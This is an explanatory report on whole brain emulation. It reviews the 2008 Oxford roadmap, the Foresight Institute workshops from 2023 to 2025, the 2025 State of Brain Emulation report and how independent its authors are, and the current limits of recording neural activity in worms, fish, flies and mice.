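# Workshops and assessments of whole brain emulation since 2023

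## What brain emulation is and what the 2008 roadmap proposed

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in software. Researchers would record the brain's activity, map its neurons and the connections between them, and use these data to build a computer model that behaves as the original did because it runs the same processes. Readers of science fiction know the idea as "uploading".

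People want brain emulation for different reasons. Neuroscientists hope for a brain on which they can run any experiment, and doctors for a quicker way to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. Others see it as a route to AI systems that share the architecture of the human mind, which might make them easier to align with human values. The economist Robin Hanson has written since the 1990s about how copyable brains would affect an economy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still described a validated emulation as a future goal, even for a worm with 300 neurons.

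### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor, memory, input and output, so that the old software runs on it. It does not model the electronics of each component, because nothing the user cares about depends on them. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute applied the word to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which later assessments use as their baseline. They called a model a simulation if it matches a system's outward results, and an emulation if it also matches the internal causal dynamics that produce them.

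They also defined the distinction between simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x, a rule f that produces the next state from the present state and the input I, and a function g that turns the state into an output: x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

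Brains probably fail this strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between two systems grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model only does things the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction between simulation and emulation, and illustrated it with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model is a simulation: it learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.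 A better language model would not solve this problem, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

Both definitions contain the phrase "at a chosen level" of detail, or something close to it, and much of the later disagreement is about which level is enough. A model might reproduce which neurons fire and when but leave out the molecules inside them. Whether it counts as an emulation depends on whether the molecules matter. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum criteria for using the word "emulation", including an accurate wiring map.

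"Whole brain" has no agreed meaning. The 2025 report requires a model to include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. Its accompanying website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), sets the threshold at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

### From a living brain to a running model

The work begins with a living animal, since the later steps destroy the brain. Researchers record what its neurons do while it senses, decides and moves. Electrodes in the brain pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of hundreds to a few thousand cells with millisecond timing. Calcium imaging covers far more cells but with less precise timing. The neurons carry a fluorescent indicator that brightens when they are active, and a microscope films them. Hospital methods such as functional MRI cover an entire human brain but cannot resolve single neurons.

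Researchers can also use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch those neurons on or off and see what changes elsewhere. This reveals causal effects, whereas passive recording gives only correlations. Researchers call all these recordings functional data and use them first to set the model's parameters and then to check its predictions.

Technicians then map the brain. After the animal dies, they fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and image the sections in order. Most laboratories use electron microscopes, which show individual synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. These microscopes reveal little about the molecules at the synapses. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes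 can resolve synapses, also preserves molecular labels.

Software next aligns the images and traces each neuron through the stack, a step called segmentation. People then proofread the tracing, correcting errors such as one neuron split into several fragments. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses that connect them.

A connectome shows which neurons are connected but not what each one does with the signals it receives, so every neuron also needs a neuron model, the equations that turn its inputs into its output. An integrate-and-fire model treats the cell as a single point that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Hodgkin-Huxley equations follow the ion channels, the pores in the cell membrane through which electric current flows, and a multi-compartment model calculates the cell's electrical activity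 separately for each stretch of its branches. Synapses can have fixed strengths or rules by which they strengthen and weaken with use. Modellers adjust the parameters until the model reproduces the firing recorded from the animal. Without recordings, they have to infer the parameters from structure, which leaves many of them undetermined.

The last step is to run the model and test it. Modellers can compare its activity with recordings they did not use to fit it. They can also connect it to a simulated or robotic body, feed it the body's sensory input, and compare the resulting movements with those of the animal. A mismatch indicates missing structure, too little functional data or a poor choice of neuron model, which helps experimenters decide what to measure next.

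Sandberg and Bostrom pictured the finished system as a brain emulator linked to a body simulator and an environment simulator. They thought a crude body and a video-game world would be enough for early tests. An emulated person would need better ones, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

### The roadmap's three requirements

The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007, with specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The participants set aside consciousness, identity and ethics and asked what capabilities researchers would need to emulate a brain.

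Sandberg and Bostrom divided the required capabilities into three groups. Scanning meant preparing, cutting and imaging an entire brain at sufficient resolution. Translation meant turning the images into a model by cleaning them up, tracing cells, identifying synapses and cell types, estimating their parameters, and writing equations for their behaviour. Simulation meant having the memory, processors and communication between processors to run the model, along with a body and an environment.

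The 2008 roadmap has no separate heading for recording the living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that scans of dead tissue would reveal how its parts function, and they made demonstrating this one of their milestones. Zanichelli and colleagues, by contrast, put recording brain function first among their three core capabilities.

The plan relied on Sandberg and Bostrom's argument that a brain can be emulated without knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. It would be enough to have a database of the relevant low-level facts and the local rules by which the brain's state changes from moment to moment. For example, if rhythmic firing across many neurons helps to bind ideas together, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm whether or not anyone understands its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that some understanding of function is necessary to know which data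 matter and to test whether the model works.

### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled, using a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala had introduced at the workshop. At level 1 a model consists of abstract modules, as in early artificial intelligence, and at level 11 it includes quantum interactions within and between molecules. Level 4 represents individual neurons, their connections and their spikes. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals involved in metabolism. Level 7 adds proteins, and by level 10 the model tracks single molecules. Modelling near level 1 takes little computing power but requires a deep understanding of what brain regions compute. Models closer to level 11 can rely on better-known physics but need vastly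 more data and computation.

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that emulation would require detail somewhere in levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. For levels 4 to 6, the group agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest axons and the necks of the small spines that carry many synapses can be 50 nanometres wide or less. These opinions came from a small, sympathetic group and were not based on experiments, but the roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6.

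Choosing any level assumes scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details of much smaller processes. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up and fades without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody can predict them accurately without modelling the small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom stated that emulation would be infeasible if the brain turned out to have no scale separation between the atomic and macroscopic levels.

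### What the roadmap left undecided

They did not claim to know whether the brain has one, at which level it would lie, or how much of a neuron's function anyone could deduce from an electron microscope image. They expected to find out by emulating small pieces of nervous tissue at several levels of detail, comparing each emulation with the original, and seeing at which level they stop matching.

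There was also a list of complications that a model of neurons and synapses might miss, with informal estimates of how likely each was to matter:

- They judged it very likely that an emulation would need short-term changes in synaptic strength, as well as neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) and ion channels that nobody had yet discovered.
- The spinal cord was likely to matter, since some learned control of movement resides there. It would add little to the workload.
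- Signals that diffuse through the fluid between cells, the chemistry of the rest of the body, and the growth of new neurons and connections were somewhat likely to matter.
- Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, were only a possibility. If they process information in fine detail, storage needs would rise at least tenfold, though the cells' slow pace would soften the effect on computation.
- Quantum computation in the brain was very unlikely, but would upset the whole plan if it occurred.

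Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulation at the level of neurons and synapses required only modest gains in microscope resolution, more work on automation, "a research push" on inferring function from structure, and normal progress in computing. Yet they named computing power and money for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold back large-scale simulations. That ranking seems odd given their own list of unknowns. Money can buy computers and microscopes, but they noted that investment is less effective at closing gaps in neuroscientific understanding.

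They also thought the order in which the capabilities matured would matter to society. If computing power came last, emulations of ever larger animals would give people years of warning. If scanning resolution or the interpretation of scans came last, researchers might move from simple brains to complex ones rather suddenly.

### Five nervous systems

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed starting with a simple animal such as the roundworm, then moving through an insect or snail to small mammals, large mammals and people. At the invertebrate stage, researchers could test an emulation by training the animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response. Later assessments follow much the same order. The table gives the sizes that Zanichelli and colleagues list on their website for the five species they covered.

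| Organism | Neurons | Synapses | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*Caenorhabditis elegans*), adult | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days after fertilisation | about 100,000 | no figure yet | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly (*Drosophila melanogaster*), adult | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
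| Human, adult | about 86 billion | no figure yet | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

The worm's neurons lie throughout its body, so the volume is that of the whole animal. The website's synapse density for the mouse is close to the 523 million synapses that software detected in one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Density may differ in other regions, including the cerebellum, which contains about three quarters of a mouse's neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed in their calculations that the human brain has 10¹⁵ connections.

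Measured by brain volume, which determines how much tissue someone has to slice and image, the step from fly to mouse is larger than the step from mouse to human. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain has roughly 10,000 times the volume. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain.

### Why a new review

Sandberg and Bostrom presented their roadmap as a first draft for others to correct as better information came in. In 2023, Sandberg chaired a meeting in Oxford with Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute, a non-profit. Duettmann wrote in the institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) that, to the best of the organisers' understanding, no significant or comprehensive evaluation had appeared since 2008.

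Expectations of AI had also changed. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom treated AI largely as a related technology that might speed up neuroscience, or might overtake emulation and remove some of the reasons for pursuing it. Over the following years, people discussing emulation generally assumed that it would take a long time, while estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, would arrive varied widely. By 2023, Duettmann wrote, many people expected AGI sooner than they had before, and some had begun to ask whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation as well.

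## Who made the assessments and how they reached their conclusions

Most of the reassessment since 2023 comes from the Foresight Institute's workshops and the 2025 report by Zanichelli, Schons and three co-authors. The institute ran a workshop each year from 2023 to 2025, where researchers, entrepreneurs and funders gave short talks and then wrote project proposals in small groups. The report's five authors spent about a year reading the literature and questioning experts. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, also held a workshop in February 2025 on the narrower problem of turning a connectome into a working model.

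A workshop shows what its participants believe, and sometimes why, whereas a literature review covers what experiments have achieved, which other people can check. In both, estimates of how long the remaining work will take depend on judgement.

### Oxfordshire, May 2023

Foresight and the Future of Humanity Institute hosted the first workshop outside Oxford on 22 and 23 May 2023. About thirty people from neuroscience, neurotechnology, AI and AI safety attended, some after applying. The organisers aimed to review the technology, outline the steps to a full emulation, judge whether a concerted effort could speed them up, and look for ethical or strategic objections.

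Foresight Institute's 2023 neurotech workshop lasted only two days. According to the agenda in *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023), short talks took up four and a half hours of the first day. The institute published summaries of 21 talks, which works out at about 13 minutes each. The working groups had an hour to form that afternoon, two hours to work the next morning and two hours after lunch to present their proposals.

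The published record is therefore a collection of opinions, and the speakers disagreed widely. The speaker from Nectome, a brain-preservation company, thought that someone could upload a human brain within five years, because the kind of neural network behind chatbots might learn the patterns in brain structure as it had learned the patterns in language. Zanichelli, later a first author of the 2025 report, doubted that wiring maps or recordings from brain implants would allow a detailed reconstruction of a human brain. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University complained that earlier speakers had ignored glia. Barry Bentley, of the Bioengineering Research Group, argued that they had overlooked signals that bypass synapses. He said that in the roundworm, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Nobody was responsible for settling these disagreements,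 and they remained unresolved when the workshop ended.

On the second day the groups presented eight proposals and the participants voted for the most promising. Foresight gave the top three $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

- **Comparative Analysis of Static Neuroimaging Modalities** came first. The group planned a survey of methods for imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins in preserved tissue, comparing their resolution, speed and cost so that funders could decide which to develop. They expected it to take four to six months. The grant was for a follow-up workshop at which they would write it.
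- **Simple Set of Neurons** came second. Its members wanted to find the simplest neural system that anyone could upload, whether a simulated network, a slice of tissue or a tiny animal, and check that a memory had survived the process. They would then repeat the exercise on more complex systems. They put the cost at $550,000 to just under $1 million, so the prize covered only the time to write a detailed experimental plan.
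- **BCI for AI safety** came third. BCI stands for brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. The group proposed trying many uses of these devices in parallel and gradually concentrating on those that worked. The grant was for a "tech tree", a map of what the devices can do now, what they may do later and how each capability might reduce the risk from AI.

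The proposals that won nothing included a plan to learn a model of a mouse from video and audio of its whole life, and a plan to delete information from artificial neural networks and see how much of their function could be recovered. A model of the brain that included glia came last. About thirty people voted for the next step they preferred, and many of them had just helped to write one of the options, so the vote is weak evidence about which approach to emulation will work.

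### What became of the winning projects

Foresight wrote in 2023 that all three winners were under development. Their later history is hard to trace because Foresight's account of the next workshop, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Naveen Rao, 2024), does not cover the prizes.

By May 2024 Logan Collins, a researcher at Washington University who had spoken in 2023 about imaging brains with X-rays, had written a preprint with colleagues comparing the prospects of whole-brain imaging technologies. The first-placed group had promised something similar, but Rao does not connect the preprint with the prize, so it may have been separate work.

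The second project resembles a platform that Randall Koene of Carboncopies presented in 2024, on which researchers try to reconstruct neural systems whose workings are already known, starting with simple ones. Again, Rao mentions no link to the prize. The third group's tech tree does not seem to have appeared under its own name, although Foresight already had a general technology tree for neurotechnology.

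### Berkeley, May 2024

The second workshop took place in Berkeley, California, on 21 and 22 May 2024, with about sixty people. It had a narrower purpose than the first. On the event page, *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), Foresight Institute invited people to explore which neurotechnologies they could safely advance soon enough to matter if AGI arrives early.

Foresight chose four "pathways" before the discussion began. Two were forms of emulation: hi-fi, which builds models from detailed brain maps, and lo-fi, which learns models from recordings and behaviour. The others were enhancing human abilities, chiefly with brain-computer interfaces, and "prosocial" AI, meaning AI systems with built-in human traits such as empathy. Participants listened to three rounds of talks, voted on approaches and sorted themselves into breakout groups. Each group listed its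 pathway's benefits, risks, costs, bottlenecks and likely duration, and the workshop combined the answers into tables.

The tables make the pathways easy to compare, but they also make the numbers look firmer than they are. Rao called the numbers "ballpark estimates, for comparative purposes only" and noted that the participants did not all agree on the timelines. Some of the estimates also conflict. The comparison table gives seven years for a human lo-fi emulation, while the summary of the lo-fi group's discussion gives up to twenty.

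The breakout groups were also small. Rao names three members of the hi-fi group: Michael Andregg, then at the computing company Fathom Radiant; Isaak Freeman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Zanichelli. Freeman and Zanichelli later co-wrote the 2025 report. The lo-fi group had seven named members, including Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the report.

Each group had a reason to keep its figures attractive, because it was pitching a project to an audience that included funders. The companies AE Studio and Protocol Labs sponsored the event by subsidising junior researchers' attendance. Two AE Studio staff members were in the prosocial group, which gave the lowest cost estimate of the four. The estimate may still be right, but nobody without a stake in the result appears to have checked it.

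### What participants thought was holding the field back

Both workshops also asked why brain emulation has moved slowly. The 2023 workshop discussed this more fully and identified mostly institutional obstacles. Funders prefer short-term scientific goals. Universities tend to sideline risky, ambitious work, which makes it hard to recruit people. Emulation needs a large organisation with shared aims, but collaboration between disciplines mostly happens in small teams. Emulation also resembles a very expensive engineering project more than ordinary research, because it would involve studying microscopic parts rather than looking for a general theory of the brain.

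The field's poor reputation was the other large obstacle. According to Foresight, many neuroscientists remain sceptical because of past setbacks and because they associate emulation with science fiction. Foresight says in particular that the Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar European programme, damaged the field's credibility with the public. Participants hoped that more positive fiction and more publicity for incremental breakthroughs would help. This might win over the public, but sceptical neuroscientists would probably need to see results.

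The organisers of the 2024 workshop surveyed participants on the top barrier to emulation research. The chart of their answers has six categories:

- too little interest, for example because other work on AI safety competes for attention;
- too few people who know neuroscience and neighbouring subjects well;
- too little money;
- no paradigms or startups that could give research a direction;
- indifference among AI safety researchers more widely;
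- other.

The chart's scale runs from 0 to 12, which suggests that no single answer drew more than about a dozen people. Apart from the lack of paradigms, none of the survey's categories is a scientific or technical problem, so anyone who thought the main barrier was proofreading, or the difficulty of inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure, would have had to choose "other". The survey therefore compares institutional complaints with one another and cannot show whether institutions or technology matter more.

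In 2023 there was also an informal poll on how likely AGI was to arrive within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. Foresight said the answers varied, but that respondents tended to consider early arrival plausible. It published no percentages.

### San Francisco, 2025, and the year after

The third workshop took place in San Francisco. Its event page, Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025), describes "a tightly curated set of 60" scientists, builders, programmers, funders and allies, but lists more than 80 presenters and participants. As before, short talks led into working groups, which presented proposals eligible for Foresight grants.

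Emulation had become a smaller part of the programme. About five of the 18 talk titles in Foresight Institute's *2025 BCI WBE AGI Workshop* (2025) concern emulation or wiring maps. Many of the others are about brain implants and AI models trained on neural data, and the guests included people from the implant companies Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics.

The discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Foresight released recordings of several talks, including one on the technological path to whole brain simulation by Ed Boyden, whose MIT laboratory invented expansion microscopy. Foresight does not seem to have published a written report like those of 2023 and 2024, so the workshop adds little to the public assessment beyond the recorded talks.

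There appears to have been no emulation workshop in 2026. In May, Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology* page was advertising a workshop in San Francisco called "AI for Frontier & Meta Science".

### The roadmap that was due in 2024

Participants in 2023 agreed most clearly that the 2008 roadmap needed updating. They sketched the goals, readership and chapters of a "WBE roadmap 2.0", which Foresight planned to publish at the 2024 workshop.

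The roadmap was still unfinished at the time of the 2024 workshop, where a working group took it up. The group had six named members, including Sandberg, Koene and Rao, and wanted a two-person team in charge "to ensure completion". They planned chapters on how to define and test success and on the main approaches and their timelines, with appendices on subjects from scanning to AI safety. The members thought the roadmap would take a few months. They also worried that writing it too early might commit people to one approach before better ones emerged.

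No such roadmap seems to have appeared since. The 2025 programme includes a talk called "Implementing the WBE Roadmap", but it is unclear from the title whether this refers to the 2008 document or its successor.

In practice, the 2025 report has taken the place of the planned roadmap. Schons wrote that he and Freeman started the work partly because the existing roadmaps were out of date, and Sandberg called the result "the most useful quantitative update I've seen" on the 2008 roadmap. The planned roadmap was to cover the uses of emulation for AI safety, but Zanichelli and colleagues wrote no chapter on this subject.

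### How the 2025 report was made

Schons and Freeman began in November 2024, intending to write a good article about brain emulation. Schons writes on the project's website that they soon found they lacked evidence for half of what they wanted to claim. The literature was spread over hundreds of papers, and much of what people knew about the state of the field existed only in private conversations. After taking hundreds of pages of notes, they decided to write a full review.

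Schons, Freeman and Zanichelli did the research for the first draft, and Zanichelli and Schons share first authorship. Shiu and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute advised them throughout. The preprint came out in October 2025, and the final edition, with complete data and figures, in January 2026. The full report is 175 pages long. Zanichelli and colleagues credit 41 experts with reviewing and shaping it, including some from MIT, Harvard, the Allen Institute and Google. The team recruited these reviewers itself, so this was not the anonymous review a journal would arrange.

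Readers can trace the report's numbers, which is its great advantage over the workshops. The report includes 24 datasets with 2,086 data points, the formulas behind its calculations, and a budget calculator whose assumptions anyone can change. Its estimates of the computing power needed to run a brain model follow a published method of counting arithmetic operations. They leave out the zebrafish larva because no reliable count of its synapses was found.

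Other parts rest on the authors' judgement or on what experts told them. They estimate that neuroscience laboratories worldwide have between a few hundred and a few thousand two-photon microscopes, the instruments most laboratories use for calcium imaging in mice. They cite a personal communication for the claim that a realistic neuron model might need hundreds of compartments. They also scored existing models of each animal from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions they devised. These scores help readers see what a model lacks, but another team might well have chosen different dimensions or given different scores.

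The preface says the report covers only five species, gives "only a glimpse" of neuromodulation and of how connections change with experience, and leaves out detailed discussion of which genes and proteins are active in each cell. It also excludes ethics, consciousness and the survival of personality. The biological omissions matter most because the report lists neuromodulators among the features whose importance for emulation nobody yet knows, and its brief treatment of neuromodulation leaves readers unable to judge how much difficulty it adds.

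### The size of the field

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goals of brain emulation. Including people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, they thought the total was probably under 5,000. They cautioned that it is "hard to pinpoint numbers", and the preface gives no method of counting. MxSchons GmbH, the company that published the report, omits this caution on its page for journalists, *Press & Media* (2025), which lists "<500 Active researchers globally".

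The three Foresight guest lists offer a rough comparison. Together they contain about 140 different names, but many of those people work on implants, AI safety or investment and would not count as emulation researchers. A core of a few hundred people therefore seems believable, though the number depends heavily on who counts. Someone who proofreads a fly connectome is doing work that emulation requires, even if they have no interest in emulating a brain.

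### How independent the assessments are

Because the field is small, many of the same people appear repeatedly. Of the 29 people Foresight named in its 2023 report, at least 16 returned in 2024, and six attended all three workshops. Four of the 2025 report's five authors took part in at least one workshop. The table shows the authors and some of the contributors who appear most often.

| Person | Foresight 2023 | Foresight 2024 | Foresight 2025 | 2025 report |
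|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niccolò Zanichelli | speaker | hi-fi group | – | joint first author |
| Maximilian Schons | – | – | participant | joint first author |
| Isaak Freeman | – | hi-fi group | speaker | author |
| Philip Shiu | – | lo-fi group | – | author |
| Anton Arkhipov | – | – | – | author |
| Anders Sandberg | co-chair | co-chair | – | contributor |
| Michael Andregg | speaker | hi-fi group | participant | contributor |
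| Logan Collins | speaker | speaker | participant | contributor |
| Michael Skuhersky | participant | prosocial group | speaker | contributor |

The overlap is smaller among the reviewers as a whole. The preprint acknowledges 39 experts by name, and 13 of them appear on a Foresight guest list. The other 26 include established neuroscientists such as Florian Engert and Tomaso Poggio. The report's account of what experiments have achieved therefore drew on a much wider group than the workshops did.

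By 2025 the Foresight Institute was also giving about $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that might make AI safer, according to *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025). It supported seven fellows a year and administered a $1 million prize for lo-fi emulation. Three speakers at the 2024 workshop, including Collins, presented work that Foresight had funded.

Foresight was also one of the 2025 report's three funders. The others were Fieldcrest Ventures (the preprint names the Fieldcrest Foundation) and MxSchons GmbH, which bears Schons's name. Glenn Clayton of Fieldcrest attended the 2025 workshop and is among the experts whom the authors thank. Shiu declared equity in Eon Systems, a company working on brain emulation. His stake is relevant because the report recommends specialised startups and focused research organisations (non-profits that each pursue one large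 engineering goal) as better suited than university laboratories to some of the work ahead.

None of this suggests that anyone misrepresented the evidence, and it is hard to see who else could have written the report, since most people with the necessary knowledge already belong to the community. Interest in emulation is least likely to distort a count of recorded neurons, which anyone can check against the original experiment. It could easily distort a judgement that emulation deserves more money, or that it could arrive in time to matter for AI. People who thought emulation misguided had little reason to apply to the workshops. Their objections were heard second-hand, as when Sandberg gave a talk in 2024 urging participants to treat "naysayers" as an unpaid focus group.

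The overlap also makes agreement between the sources weaker evidence. Participants in 2023 thought that emulation needed a large, structured organisation, and the 2025 report came to a similar view, but Zanichelli took part in both, so the two are not independent. The same problem can affect later writing, such as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that relies primarily on the 2025 report. Remarks that run against a speaker's interests are more informative, such as the doubts about reconstructing a human brain that Zanichelli expressed in 2023 to a room full of people who hoped to do it.

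## Recording brain activity: the shortage of functional data

In their summary, Zanichelli and colleagues say a shortage of experimental data is the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The shortage includes data on wiring, molecules and behaviour, but they expect it to last longest for functional data, because researchers can record neurons only while the animal is alive.

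### Why an emulation needs recordings

Modellers need functional data to set the parameters that a wiring map doesn't provide. A fly's brain has about 50 million synapses, so a model with a separate strength for each has 50 million unknown numbers, not counting the parameters of the cells themselves. Without recordings, modellers have to make assumptions, such as giving every synapse the same strength. Recordings also test a finished model more strictly than behaviour does, because a model can produce the right movement through the wrong internal process.

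### Electrodes, calcium imaging and voltage imaging

Electrodes measure electrical signals directly. In the patch-clamp method, a researcher seals a glass pipette onto a neuron's membrane and records its current or voltage with microsecond precision. A researcher can record only one or a few cells at a time this way, and the cells usually deteriorate within minutes or hours. Electrode arrays, such as the thin Neuropixels probes, have many contacts that detect spikes from nearby cells. An implanted array sometimes works for months or years, although the surrounding tissue reacts to it.

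Arrays record only activity close to a probe. The totals in published datasets can make this easy to overlook. One mouse dataset that Zanichelli and colleagues describe contains signals from more than 200,000 cells, but they come from 81 mice, and each recording captured a few hundred to a few thousand cells at once.

In calcium imaging, the indicator glows when it binds the calcium that enters a firing neuron, so the glow lags behind the spike. A common indicator, GCaMP7f, takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and another 150 to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Newer indicators brighten within 2 to 7 milliseconds, but the microscope is often slower. A typical microscope images one thin plane of tissue 30 times a second, but when it covers several planes, it images each one only one to five times a second.

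Depth is another limit. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light because it scatters less, can image 600 to 800 micrometres into a mouse's cortex. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, but they are slower and heat the tissue more. Most of a mouse's brain lies deeper than either can reach. Larval zebrafish are transparent, so light reaches nearly all their neurons. A fly's brain is just as small, but its air-filled breathing tubes scatter and distort light.

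Voltage imaging uses indicators that sit in the cell membrane and change brightness with the voltage across it. They can show single spikes and the small voltage changes that do not lead to a spike. The signal is faint because the membrane holds much less indicator than the inside of the cell. A change of 100 millivolts alters the brightness by 2 to 50%, whereas a calcium indicator's signal can exceed 1,000%. Researchers compensate with stronger light, which damages the cells, so sessions usually last only minutes.

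| Method | Neurons at once, 2008 | Neurons at once, 2025 | Samples per second | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode arrays | a few hundred | several thousand | 10,000–50,000 | days to weeks, sometimes years |
| Calcium imaging | a few thousand | about 1 million (mouse cortex) | 1–30 | hours, repeatable over months |
| Voltage imaging | hundreds | tens of thousands (larval zebrafish) | 200 or more | minutes |

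Most of these methods also work best when the animal cannot move its head. A mouse can carry a microscope weighing less than three grams, but such a microscope records only about 1,000 neurons at a time. Zebrafish larvae swim in bursts and turn at up to 600 degrees a second, so some laboratories keep a larva in view by moving its chamber to cancel its motion. This makes the fish swim less often, more slowly and less far. Recordings from restrained animals therefore cover only part of the behaviour that an emulation should reproduce.

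Chemical signals are even harder to record. Tested sensors exist for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons release as signals), while studies of the mouse brain have found 500 to 850 peptides, roughly half of them classical neuropeptides.

### How much recording has improved since 2008

To compare such different methods, Zanichelli and colleagues adapted a measure of data bandwidth. They multiplied the number of neurons in a recording by the number of samples per second, capping the rate at 200 so that very fast electrodes would not dominate. On this measure, recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008.

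The measure ranks methods in an unexpected order. A recording of a million mouse neurons twice a second scores 2 million. The best voltage recording of a larval zebrafish covers about 30,000 neurons 200 times a second and scores 6 million, although it comes from a single fish. An array that records 3,000 cells scores 600,000. Recording a whole fly brain would require a score of 28 million, and a whole mouse brain 14 billion. The score does not account for how long a recording lasts, which favors voltage imaging.

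The hundredfold figure does not fit easily with Zanichelli and colleagues' own summary, in which they put growth at roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, the improvement from 2008 to 2025 would be only about fifteenfold. The higher figure may compare record-setting experiments, while the lower one follows a long-term trend. Growth also sped up once optical methods spread. An Allen Institute article from May 2026 also gives a factor of about 100, but its figure covers only neuron counts over 25 years.

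Recording the whole mouse brain would need more than 2,000 times the bandwidth of the zebrafish recording. Closing that gap would take nearly thirty years at the faster rate and nearly fifty at the slower one. This assumes that no physical limit intervenes, but Zanichelli and colleagues think one might.

### No whole brain yet

As of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to see single spikes. The closest attempts each fell short in a different way:

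- In larval zebrafish, calcium imaging reached about 80% of the brain, but with only about one image a second. Voltage imaging was fast enough for spikes but covered only a quarter to a third of the neurons.
- In the roundworm, the largest study recorded about 150 of the 300 neurons, 1.7 times a second, in roughly 60 freely moving animals. Each session lasted 16 minutes, less than a thousandth of a worm's two-week life.
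- In the fruit fly, one group filmed the volume of the whole brain 28 times a second after surgically removing the breathing tubes. Each measurement spanned about 10 micrometres in depth, whereas most of the fly's cell bodies are 2 to 6 micrometres across, so the images could not separate individual cells.
- In the mouse, a million neurons is between 1 and 2% of the brain. Human recordings come from tiny volumes in patients undergoing clinical care.

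The single-spike requirement fits the worm poorly, because researchers think only a few of its neurons spike. Recordings of the worm still fall short on coverage, even though scientists first published its wiring in 1986. Its body bends and stretches as it moves, so software struggles to follow each neuron from one image to the next.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers will be able to map ever larger brains while single-cell recording in the same brains remains limited. Mapping is currently ahead in the worm and the fly, which have complete wiring maps but no matching recordings. In the zebrafish larva, recordings already cover most of the brain, while researchers are still proofreading the map. In the mouse, researchers have recorded a million neurons at once, but the largest piece of tissue they have densely mapped contains about 120,000.

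The forecast is plausible for physical reasons. A laboratory can slice and image a dead brain for years, using as many microscopes as it can afford. In a living brain, light scatters, heats the tissue and damages cells, and every implant displaces some of the tissue it is meant to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the whole human brain at the level of single cells will never be possible. Emulating a large brain would therefore mean inferring what most of its neurons do from their structure.

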